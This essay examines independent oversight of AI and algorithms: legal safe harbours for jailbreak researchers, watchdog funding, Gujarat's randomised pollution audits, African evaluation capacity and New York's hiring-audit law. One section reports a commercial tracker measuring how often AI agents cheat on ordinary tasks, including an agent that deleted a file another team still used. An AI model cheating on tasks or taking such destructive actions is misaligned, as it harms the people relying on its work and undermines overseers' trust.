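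Political pressure can have the same result. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where Thiel found illegal images in AI training data, lost its funding and leaders after a congressional subpoena and private lawsuits over its separate work on disinformation. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) argues that one such lawsuit had already silenced researchers by the time a court threw it out.

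Most of these cases, however, concern social media. No AI developer appears to have sued an outsider simply for testing its model, and academics regularly publish new jailbreaks. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reply in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that much of this work comes from laboratories connected to the companies, and that thousands of researchers without such connections may be unwilling to take the risk. Nobody has measured how many studies this reluctance prevents.

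### Why companies keep restrictive terms

The terms of service exist mainly to stop misuse. A person who asks a model how to make a nerve agent may be a researcher or someone planning an attack, and the company can't tell which from the request. If everyone who claimed to be doing research were exempt, attackers would claim it too. Companies also worry that published jailbreaks will help criminals.

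Klyman and colleagues answer that testing adds no danger because hostile governments will find the flaws anyway. But a published method can help people who would never have found it themselves. Their better argument is that protection should depend on conduct. Under the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect other users' privacy and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days, which an attacker would not do. However, a company has to decide at once whether to block a suspicious account, and it can check only afterwards whether the user met these conditions.

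Legal caution is another reason. Klyman and colleagues say that some companies support the idea of protecting researchers, but that several have indicated they will not change their policies until a government makes them.

### What a safe harbour can promise

A safe harbour protects good-faith researchers who follow set rules. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for one. In the accompanying paper, Longpre and colleagues divide the safe harbour into two commitments.

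The legal commitment is a promise not to sue. The company would treat the research as authorised under the anti-hacking act, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any terms that forbid the work. The technical commitment is a promise not to ban researchers' accounts, with an independent appeal for anyone banned by mistake. Both commitments would cover research into any flaw, including bias and harmful content. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, a decision Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves.

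The paper suggests that universities and non-profits approve projects and take responsibility for any misuse, so that researchers can be distinguished from attackers in advance. This could work well for research on biological weapons, where a mistake would be dangerous. But the company could recognise the approved accounts and, if it wanted to cheat, give them better answers than the public gets. A newspaper checking a company's claims would therefore be wise to use an ordinary account, although this would leave it with less protection.

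After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour for security research to cover "academic model safety research", though it was unclear what that phrase covered.

In January 2026, HackerOne offered companies a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise that they will not take legal action over good-faith research, will grant limited exemptions from their terms and will support researchers if a third party sues them, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). It is available to HackerOne's customers and covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the toymaker FoloToy had adopted it, researchers could have tested the teddy bear Kumma without fear of legal action from FoloToy, but they would have had no such promise from OpenAI, whose model generated the bear's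 answers.

A voluntary safe harbour also can't bind a prosecutor, an immigration officer or a company that refuses to join. X would have had no reason to offer one to CCDH. A law could protect researchers from unwilling companies, and Europe already has one for large online platforms. The Commission fined X in December 2025 partly because X banned eligible researchers from scraping, and that fine prompted the US government to act against Ahmed.

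## Who pays for independent oversight, and does it matter?

Most watchdogs sell little or nothing, so donors pay for their legal defense as well as their research. A watchdog that refuses money from the companies it examines usually depends on a few foundations instead, and it may still depend on those companies for things other than money.

### Where the money comes from

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, is funded mainly by donations. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Its list of funders also includes foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, pooled funds, wealthy individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, but gives no amounts. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU AI Office. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that a policy with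 six levels of secrecy covers information about funding and relationships with AI companies. This secrecy may protect donors who want privacy, but it makes METR harder to check.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's capabilities and data centres, is more open about its funding. *Our funding* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given Epoch AI at least $34.6 million since March 2025. The table compares some of these sums with two public budgets.

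| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, one year | £66 million |
| Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI, October 2026 | $22.7 million |
| METR's funding request for three lines of research in 2026 | About $15 million |
| US testing centre, maximum for fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund to METR, 2025 | $548,000 |
| OpenAI to METR, free computing for one investigation | About $400,000 |
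| Survival and Flourishing Fund to a Cornell University AI laboratory, 2025 | $170,000 |

METR made the request in its *Progress Report* (2025), estimating that it needed about $5 million for each line of research. The two grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund are listed in Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*. They are less certain than the rest because the database marks its METR entry as needing attention.

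In October, one donor granted a single research group more than twice what Congress allowed the American testing centre for a year. A grant can cover several years, so the annual gap may be smaller. Still, private donors can match the funding of a weak public body, at least in the field that interests them most.

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It isn't on METR's list of donors, but the list does include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, and Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded. Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic in 2021, and Schmidt and Moskovitz took part. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, but some of its money comes from people who have invested in one.

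This connection doesn't show that anyone has softened a report. Tallinn has campaigned for much stricter limits on AI, and early investors may since have sold or given away their shares. But a reader of METR's work on Anthropic would reasonably want to know about the connection.

The groups that study consumer products and public algorithms rely on other donors. AI Forensics has named as its core funders the Open Society Foundations, founded by George Soros; Luminate, founded by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife; and the Limelight Foundation. Other work depends on money for a single project. A Dutch internet fund, SIDN, and a European network of data journalists supported AlgorithmWatch's study of Instagram, while the Pulitzer Center, an American journalism charity, supported Lighthouse Reports' work on welfare algorithms. CCDH says that it takes no money from technology companies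 or governments, but X's lawyers alleged in 2023 that it took money from both.

These donors can also withdraw their funding, which leaves a group with one main funder without a good way to respond. In 2023 the Open Society Foundations told staff that they planned to end most of their funding within the European Union, where AI Forensics, AlgorithmWatch and Lighthouse Reports are all based.

ICAAD, a human rights organisation, complains that society asks groups "running on the smallest budgets to watch systems built with trillions". ICAAD is itself looking for funders, but the imbalance it describes is real. Funding also varies widely among the watchdogs. A Cornell laboratory that studies responsible AI received $170,000, less than 1% of Epoch AI's October grant, from the same fund that supports METR.

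### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays for oversight comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and send a report to the state regulator.

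Under the scheme's rules, no auditor could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233:

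- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

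Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of plants just under the limit, where a false figure looks plausible, but the engineers found only 19% there.

Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Honest auditors volunteering for the new system can't explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants where someone other than the plant had chosen and paid them.

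Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, reports a 28% reduction.

That second result is less certain than the first. Its margin of error is nearly as large as the estimate, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants.

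Plants cleaned up when an honest report could lead the regulator to shut them down. The regulator sent a closure notice or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the effect of each one is unknown. Auditors' reported readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize it separately. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They also warn that the effect might fade, for example if the people doing the checks began colluding with the auditors.

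Gujarat began randomly assigning auditors to plants statewide in 2015. Software now makes the assignments, so neither the regulator nor the auditor controls them, and the plants pay a fixed price. The polluter can therefore pay for an honest audit, as long as it can't choose the auditor or bargain over the fee.

### What carries over to AI

METR avoids one fault of the old system because it takes no fee from the companies it assesses. But the new rules in Gujarat also required each plant to accept the auditor assigned to it, whereas OpenAI chose METR and could choose someone else next time. For non-profit evaluators, letting companies choose their auditor is therefore a bigger problem than the fee.

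Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and few organisations can test them well. An evaluator also needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complicated fields like financial auditing, which would make sense in AI too. Someone, probably a government, would need the authority to impose these assignments.

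Repeat checks would transfer more easily, at least for some kinds of work. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests, provided the company kept the same model version available. But while the engineers in Gujarat could measure chimney emissions, nobody has an instrument that measures the risk of losing control of an AI system. A bonus for accuracy could therefore reward evaluators for counting failures correctly, but not for judging what those failures mean.

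The most obvious missing feature is the regulator's power to punish. If an honest report has no consequences, a company has much less reason to respond to it than Gujarat's dirtiest plants did.

The reform of financial auditing was a half-measure. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to supervise auditors and punish bad ones, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. In 2013, this was the normal arrangement in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of.

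Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would also make auditors disclose financial ties and would standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They say alternatives to companies paying their auditors should be "urgently explored". These are sensible proposals, though several of the authors work for organisations that would gain from a larger market for audits. The Gujarat results suggest that changing who pays should come first, because the old scheme there already had accreditation and penalties and still produced mostly useless reports.

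### Help that isn't cash

The free computing that OpenAI provided for METR's investigation was worth nearly three quarters as much as METR's recorded 2025 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR discloses that it also uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies for its ordinary research and engineering. An evaluator needs some access to a company's model to test it, but free access for everyday work is more like a subsidy. If a company withdrew it after a harsh report, METR would have to raise the money elsewhere or do less.

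Companies also help to train future evaluators. MATS's *Financial Transparency* records that OpenAI gave MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, product access worth an estimated $120,000 in March 2026. Donors could fund this kind of support fairly cheaply, so that recipients need not rely on AI companies for it. Coefficient Giving, for example, gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing in July 2026.

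In December 2024, OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had written. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them, which many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. The undisclosed connection made the score less valuable, even if nobody cheated.

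A watchdog's hope of being invited back by companies may influence it more than any gift, and donor funding cannot remove that pressure. METR acknowledges the pressure in the footnote to the Hugging Face report. Its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the need for good relations with companies also shaped that project's design. For example, METR offered participants a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company drop out without METR announcing it. If so, readers of the report could not know whether the companies in it were simply the ones that liked their results.

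Evaluators and AI companies also hire from the same small group of people. In 2025 METR recruited an economist from OpenAI, and Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI before founding an auditing institute. Former employees know where problems are likely to be, and some leave because they disagree with the company. The risk is greater when people move from evaluators to companies, since an evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy it. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. These would be expensive in a field with so few experts, because people who can't switch for a year will expect to be paid for the wait.

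High pay at AI companies makes this worse. Barnes, who founded METR, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that fundraising limited METR's hiring, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering". She also said then that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. METR has since ruled out donations from employees of frontier companies, giving up potential donations from some of the richest people who care about its work.

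### A commercial tester ranks its market

Gray Swan is a company, so it can't rely on donors. It tests AI systems and sells protections for them, and the developers of leading models are likely customers. Anthropic, for example, has published results from Gray Swan's tests in reports on its models. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public ranking of models from these same developers.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 78 models and 17 sets of tests, including tests of how easily people can get help with chemical or biological weapons. The test that attracted the most attention measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another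 team was still using.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven best scores all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps because those two companies worked harder on the problem. Gray Swan could also have favoured its best customers, but lenient marking of borderline cases would not explain a gap of 62 percentage points. Gray Swan published Google's poor result even though Google is an equally attractive customer.

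The choice of tests could introduce a subtler bias. A company that decides which hazards to measure can leave out those on which a customer does badly, without changing any scores. Gray Swan has an independence policy and says it publishes every result, but outsiders can't repeat its tests because it keeps the questions private to prevent developers from training their models on them. The tracker also includes a version of an Nvidia model that carries the name of Gray Swan's own product, Cygnet, so the company appears to be grading itself as well.

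Gray Swan could adapt a remedy from Gujarat and still keep the questions secret. It could give them to a body that doesn't compete with it, such as the AI Security Institute, which would rerun a random sample and publish any differences.

### When the backing ends

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, founded the Stanford Internet Observatory in 2019 with $5 million from Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist. Within five years it was one of the best-known academic groups studying online abuse, and its staff included David Thiel, who found the illegal images in LAION-5B.

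The Stanford Internet Observatory's work on false claims about elections and vaccines drew a congressional subpoena and lawsuits, which had cost Stanford millions of dollars in legal fees by 2024. Alex Stamos stepped down as director in November 2023. In June 2024 Platformer reported that the university was not renewing the contract of the research director, Renée DiResta, and was winding the group down. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory, but said that the founding grants would soon run out. It moved the work on child safety to another part of the university.

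The group might have survived either the loss of funding or the political attacks alone. Universities often find new donors when a grant ends, and rich universities can pay lawyers. But political attacks can also drive donors away, because those who fund a group under investigation may expect a subpoena too. The attack targeted the group's election research, but Thiel's discovery came from the same small team. When a funder backs a few large institutions, an attack on one project can put unrelated work at risk.

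Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) also compares AI evaluators with the researchers it accuses of building a "censorship industry". It attacks METR for its chief executive's views on immigration and for working with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the US government. The group is partisan, and a chief executive's views on immigration are not evidence of the quality of a model test. But it complains that METR is too close to the government, while others say METR is too close to Anthropic, so no choice of funder would satisfy both.

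### Would public money be better?

Defenders of philanthropy can point out that somebody always sets the priorities. Coefficient Giving spent $2.7 million on Epoch AI's public tracker of data centres, which anyone can use, including governments that had not built their own. A donor can also back an unpopular idea for years before it wins votes. Coefficient's predecessor was funding research on AI risks long before any country had a testing institute. But there are few such donors, so a harm that doesn't interest them may go unexamined, and fewer billionaires support welfare claimants than support work on the future of humanity.

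Public funding also leaves researchers dependent on their funder. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation cancelled grants for research on misinformation, saying that such work no longer matched its priorities. Losing a government grant after an election is as final as losing private funding when a billionaire changes his mind, though it is more predictable.

Governments can nevertheless pay for scrutiny of themselves if the law keeps ministers at a distance. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, crudely averaged people's annual income to accuse welfare recipients of owing money. It raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people. Internal lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the legislation. ICAAD credits a court challenge by Victoria Legal Aid with ending the scheme in 2019, and treats the case as proof of what civil society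 can do. But Victoria Legal Aid is a public body that gets most of its money from the state and federal governments, so the federal government was helping to fund the challenge to its own scheme.

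## Do watchdogs reach the countries where the state is weakest?

Victoria Legal Aid could fight Robodebt because Australia funds public-interest lawyers and its courts can rule against ministers. Substituting watchdogs for the state would matter most in countries that have neither, but watchdogs need skilled staff, computers, money and legal protection, which are often scarce where the state is weak.

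### Who controls AI testing in Africa?

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources in academic databases, reports and code repositories, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Each project had to evaluate something identifiable, concern African languages, institutions or users, and have enough public documentation. Three researchers coded every project separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They used four dimensions:

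- Power: who decides what to test and how, and who controls the computing, data, funding and access to models.
- Access: who may use these resources, for how long, and whether a provider can withdraw them.
- Adequacy: whether the test is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the system.
- Independence: whether the evaluators can choose what to test, publish the results and continue without anyone's approval.

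The projects fell into three patterns.

| Pattern | Who designed the test | Who controlled the resources | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, sometimes with African input | Outsiders | 4 | None or minimal in two; not assessed in two |
| Dependent innovation | Africans | Outsiders, or no models run | 5 | Partial in three; two were desk studies |
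| Constrained independence | Africans | Africans, fully or partly | 3 | High in two, partial in one |

In one extractive collaboration, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans to a team in Barcelona, which did all the analysis. The work needed only one ordinary graphics card, so the hospitals were not left out for lack of expensive hardware. In an example of dependent innovation, the African research community Masakhane translated two tests into six languages and ran them on OpenAI and Anthropic models. OpenAI provided free credits and employed several of the co-authors.

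Only Sunbird AI in Uganda and a team from South African universities achieved high independence. A foundation paid for Sunbird's roughly 20 hours on high-end processors, and the South African team used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. These projects show that good work can be done on a small budget, but neither checked a frontier developer's product. Sunbird tested speech recognition models that it had trained itself, and the South African team adapted existing models to classify the sentiment of tweets.

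Teams that designed a test without controlling the resources to run it never had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat a foundation grant as under the evaluator's control, but a company's free credits as only partly under its control. That is reasonable while the grant lasts, but the foundation can decline to renew it.

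The 12 projects are not a representative sample. Two ran no models, and two concern Kenya's AI Safety Institute, a government body. Groups from outside Africa led four, and the African lead institutions were in Kenya, Uganda, South Africa and Rwanda or belonged to pan-African networks. A search of published documents also can't find groups that never had the money to publish, so the study probably misses the countries where watchdogs are weakest.

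### Kenya's role in joint testing

To find out whether the pattern was specific to Africa, Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The table counts the tests in which each network member had a recorded role.

| Member | Took part | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
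| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya, the only African member, began by checking and analysing answers in Kiswahili. In July 2025 it also wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. There is no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise.

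Canada has no such record either, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. Both countries may have chosen their roles, and the published reports may leave out some of what they did. Two of the three exercises in this comparison also appear in the African sample, so the two are not fully independent.

The division of work matters because the people most able to notice a mistake may not control the tools. In the July exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model, and were generally least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues don't claim that Kenya's limited role caused the errors in Kiswahili. The network had no Indian member to check the Telugu and Hindi.

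### Telangana's food cards

In 2016 the government of Telangana, an Indian state of more than 30 million people, began using software called Samagra Vedika to help decide which families qualified for subsidised food. The software combines records from as many as 30 databases and flags families that appear to break a rule, for example by owning a car. Because the databases spell names differently, the software can only estimate which records belong to the same person. It wrongly matched Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali, and officials refused a food card to Syed Ali's wife, Bismillah Bee.

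Al Jazeera investigated the system with support from the Pulitzer Center, which republished the story as *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024). The story reports that between 2014 and 2019 the state cancelled more than 1.86 million cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice.

But a local activist, SQ Masood, had gone to court before the reporters published. The News Minute reported that in April 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered Telangana to recheck all of the roughly 1.9 million cancelled cards in person. By July, 491,899 families had applied for a recheck. The state had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471 of them, or 7.5%.

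The reporters concluded that the state had wrongly cancelled at least 7.5% of the cards, but the figures don't establish that 7.5% is a minimum. Families with a strong case were probably more likely to apply, so the rate among all cancelled cards could be lower. It could also be higher, because some eligible families may not have heard about the recheck and officials often trusted the software over a family's evidence. Some cards were also cancelled before the software was in use. The count of 15,471 is more reliable than the percentage because the state itself accepted that those families qualified.

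Outsiders could not find out how often the software made mistakes. The state refused to release the code, saying that its maker, Posidex, had "rights over" it. Amnesty International (2024) spent a year trying to get around this. It planned to buy access to the general Posidex product behind Samagra Vedika, enter invented records and see which the software wrongly matched. The price was too high, and Amnesty never completed the audit. Amnesty also found that requests under information laws had almost always failed when a private company owned the software.

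The remedy was also incomplete. In November 2023 Telangana's High Court found two women eligible for food cards, but they had to wait for the state to issue new cards, according to The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative newsroom. When the state invited applications in January 2024, it was still using the same software, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

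Telangana is a poor example of watchdogs replacing the state, because Masood's success depended on a Supreme Court that could order 1.9 million checks. Across India, states and territories have deleted 24.9 million ration cards since 2020 for various reasons, according to Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years*. Reporters can't investigate that many cases one family at a time.

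### Kenya's data workers

In Nairobi, young people working for the outsourcing company Sama reviewed violent and abusive posts for Facebook. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that some said they had to watch horrific content eight hours a day for about $414 a month. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, described the conditions to Time magazine in February 2022 and sued Meta and Sama that May. In January 2023 Sama dismissed more than 180 moderators, who then brought their own case.

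Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it wasn't registered in Kenya. It lost that argument in 2023 and again on appeal in September 2024, according to a timeline in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. The labour court postponed a ruling due in February 2026. In April it ordered senior officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify, according to Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). Campaigners were still calling for compensation in November, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026). More than four and a half years after Motaung sued, no court appears to have decided whether Meta owes the moderators anything.

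In February 2026 other Sama workers, who labelled data for Meta, told journalists that they had seen people undressing and using the toilet in footage from Meta's smart glasses. Two Swedish newspapers and the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa ran the investigation jointly. Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed on 31 March that it was also investigating, according to HapaKenya (2026). The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* reports that Meta then ended its contract with Sama and 1,108 workers received six days' notice. Other workers may now hesitate to talk to reporters, although the cancellation doesn't prove that Meta was retaliating.

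Kenyan courts also hear cases from people in countries with less freedom. Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal group, sued Meta in Nairobi in December 2022, alleging that its algorithms amplified hatred in Ethiopia during the Tigray war. Facebook users had denounced one plaintiff's father, a Tigrayan professor at Bahir Dar University, in the weeks before a group of men shot him dead outside his home. According to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), the High Court accepted the case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when it was filed. Sama, the contractor doing that work, stopped three months later, so future victims may find it harder to sue there. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs, so the courts may be helping foreigners without the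 government's support.

### Aid registration in eastern Congo

The Democratic Republic of Congo is a harder test. War has displaced millions of people in the east of the country, and they may need to register and prove their identity to get aid. When registration fails, they rarely have an official body to complain to. Local groups in provinces such as North Kivu give them legal guidance, record their grievances and press for a remedy, according to *The Illusion of Governance* (2026), an article from Forus, an international network of civil society organisations.

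This work is useful, and perhaps the only help available. But Forus doesn't name a registration system, count the complaints or describe a decision that a local group managed to reverse. The article shows that these groups detect problems, but not that they can verify how the technology works or get it corrected. Forus itself describes civil society "not as a substitute for governance, but as one of its most active engines".

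### Why so much goes unexamined

Few groups anywhere act as AI watchdogs. In a 2026 survey by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, only 17% of respondents said their organisation tried to influence how others develop, use or regulate AI. About a third wanted to but did not. A Nigerian respondent said the country lacked local experts who could audit companies' systems, and one in Afghanistan said security concerns made such work impossible. Some groups feared their government would cancel their registration if they criticised its use of AI.

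Language adds to the cost. A chatbot test that needs 680 questions in one language needs 3,400 in five, plus translators. AI companies usually charge by the token and in dollars. If a test costs $1,000 in English and the same questions take twice as many tokens in a local language, the price doubles to $2,000. If the local currency then loses 30% of its value against the dollar, the bill in local money rises by another 43%.

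Free credits help teams test models, but they run out, and Adan and colleagues found no provider programme that offered long-term access with automatic renewal. A team that tests one model may therefore be unable to test the next. English also dominates international meetings on AI policy, and people from poorer countries often can't get visas or afford the travel.

Local newspapers could fill some of the gap, but Timcke argues in *African media must follow the money* that many African reporters treat AI as a story about technology instead of power. He adds that governments increasingly use laws against "fake news" to suppress dissent. A reporter who has evidence may therefore be unable to publish it safely.

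Some governments also restrict money from abroad, which matters most where local donors are scarce. India requires organisations to get official permission to receive foreign donations. Amnesty's Indian branch stopped work in 2020 after the authorities froze its bank accounts, accusing it of evading these rules.

These gaps also affect global databases of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, relies heavily on news reports, and the OECD's incident monitor is built from news articles. A country with few reporters can therefore appear to have few incidents. Telangana's errors could enter such a database once Al Jazeera had published them, but a complaint filed in North Kivu and never published can't. Anyone who uses these databases to decide where oversight is needed may overlook the places that have the least oversight.

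### Brazil and Nigeria

Local groups have nevertheless influenced national policy in some countries. Researchers cited by CIVICUS say an early AI bill in Brazil took "a very light touch and minimalistic approach" that suited the industry. Civil society groups fought it, and legislators moved on to a more comprehensive bill that would put stricter duties on riskier systems. CIVICUS counts this as a success for the campaigners. But the new bill had not become law when CIVICUS published its survey, and companies were lobbying harder against it. Brazil also has an established network of digital rights groups, which few of the weakest states can match.

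A court in Nigeria has gone further and bound a company. In September 2026, a Lagos judge ruled that Meta's contract with Nigerian users gave it no legal basis for profiling them for advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). The judge gave Meta eight weeks to comply. The $100,000 payment is tiny for Meta, but changing how it profiles users in Nigeria could cost it far more.

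## Does exposure change anything when no authority enforces?

The Nigerian users who beat Meta in court had a law that supported their claim and a judge willing to apply it. Many other watchdogs take their findings to an authority that rarely enforces the law it has, or that won't say whether it is acting. New York City's hiring law and California's SB 53 both leave much of the search for violations to outsiders.

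### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must have it independently audited every year for racial and sex bias, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

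The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software without breaking this law. Illinois has gone further and has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

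In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required audits and notices to candidates, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule people. Each employer decides whether this description fits, so two companies could use identical software and only one would have to publish an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell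 whether the employer has broken the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

The audits that employers published look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that threshold. Some also had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. Hiding a bad audit can make financial sense because, at $1,500 a day, it might cost an employer $547,500 a year, while publishing it could provide evidence for a much larger discrimination claim.

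### Two complaints in two years

The city relied on job seekers to report violations. DCWP's web page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites complaints about employers that used a tool without the required audit, but rejected applicants may not know that software assessed them. DCWP received only two complaints about these tools in the two years to June 2025, according to Hoodline (2026).

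The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed those two years and in December 2025 called the city's enforcement "ineffective" (summarised by the law firm DLA Piper in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer instead (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

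The DCWP had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality and auditor independence. The audits were public, so better access doesn't explain the difference. The DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had relevant experts.

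The way the department chose the 32 companies may have been a bigger mistake. Timko and Schmidt explain that it took the names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had identified employers with published audits. Because the city relied on these outside searches, it checked only employers that had at least tried to comply and would have missed any that ignored the law completely.

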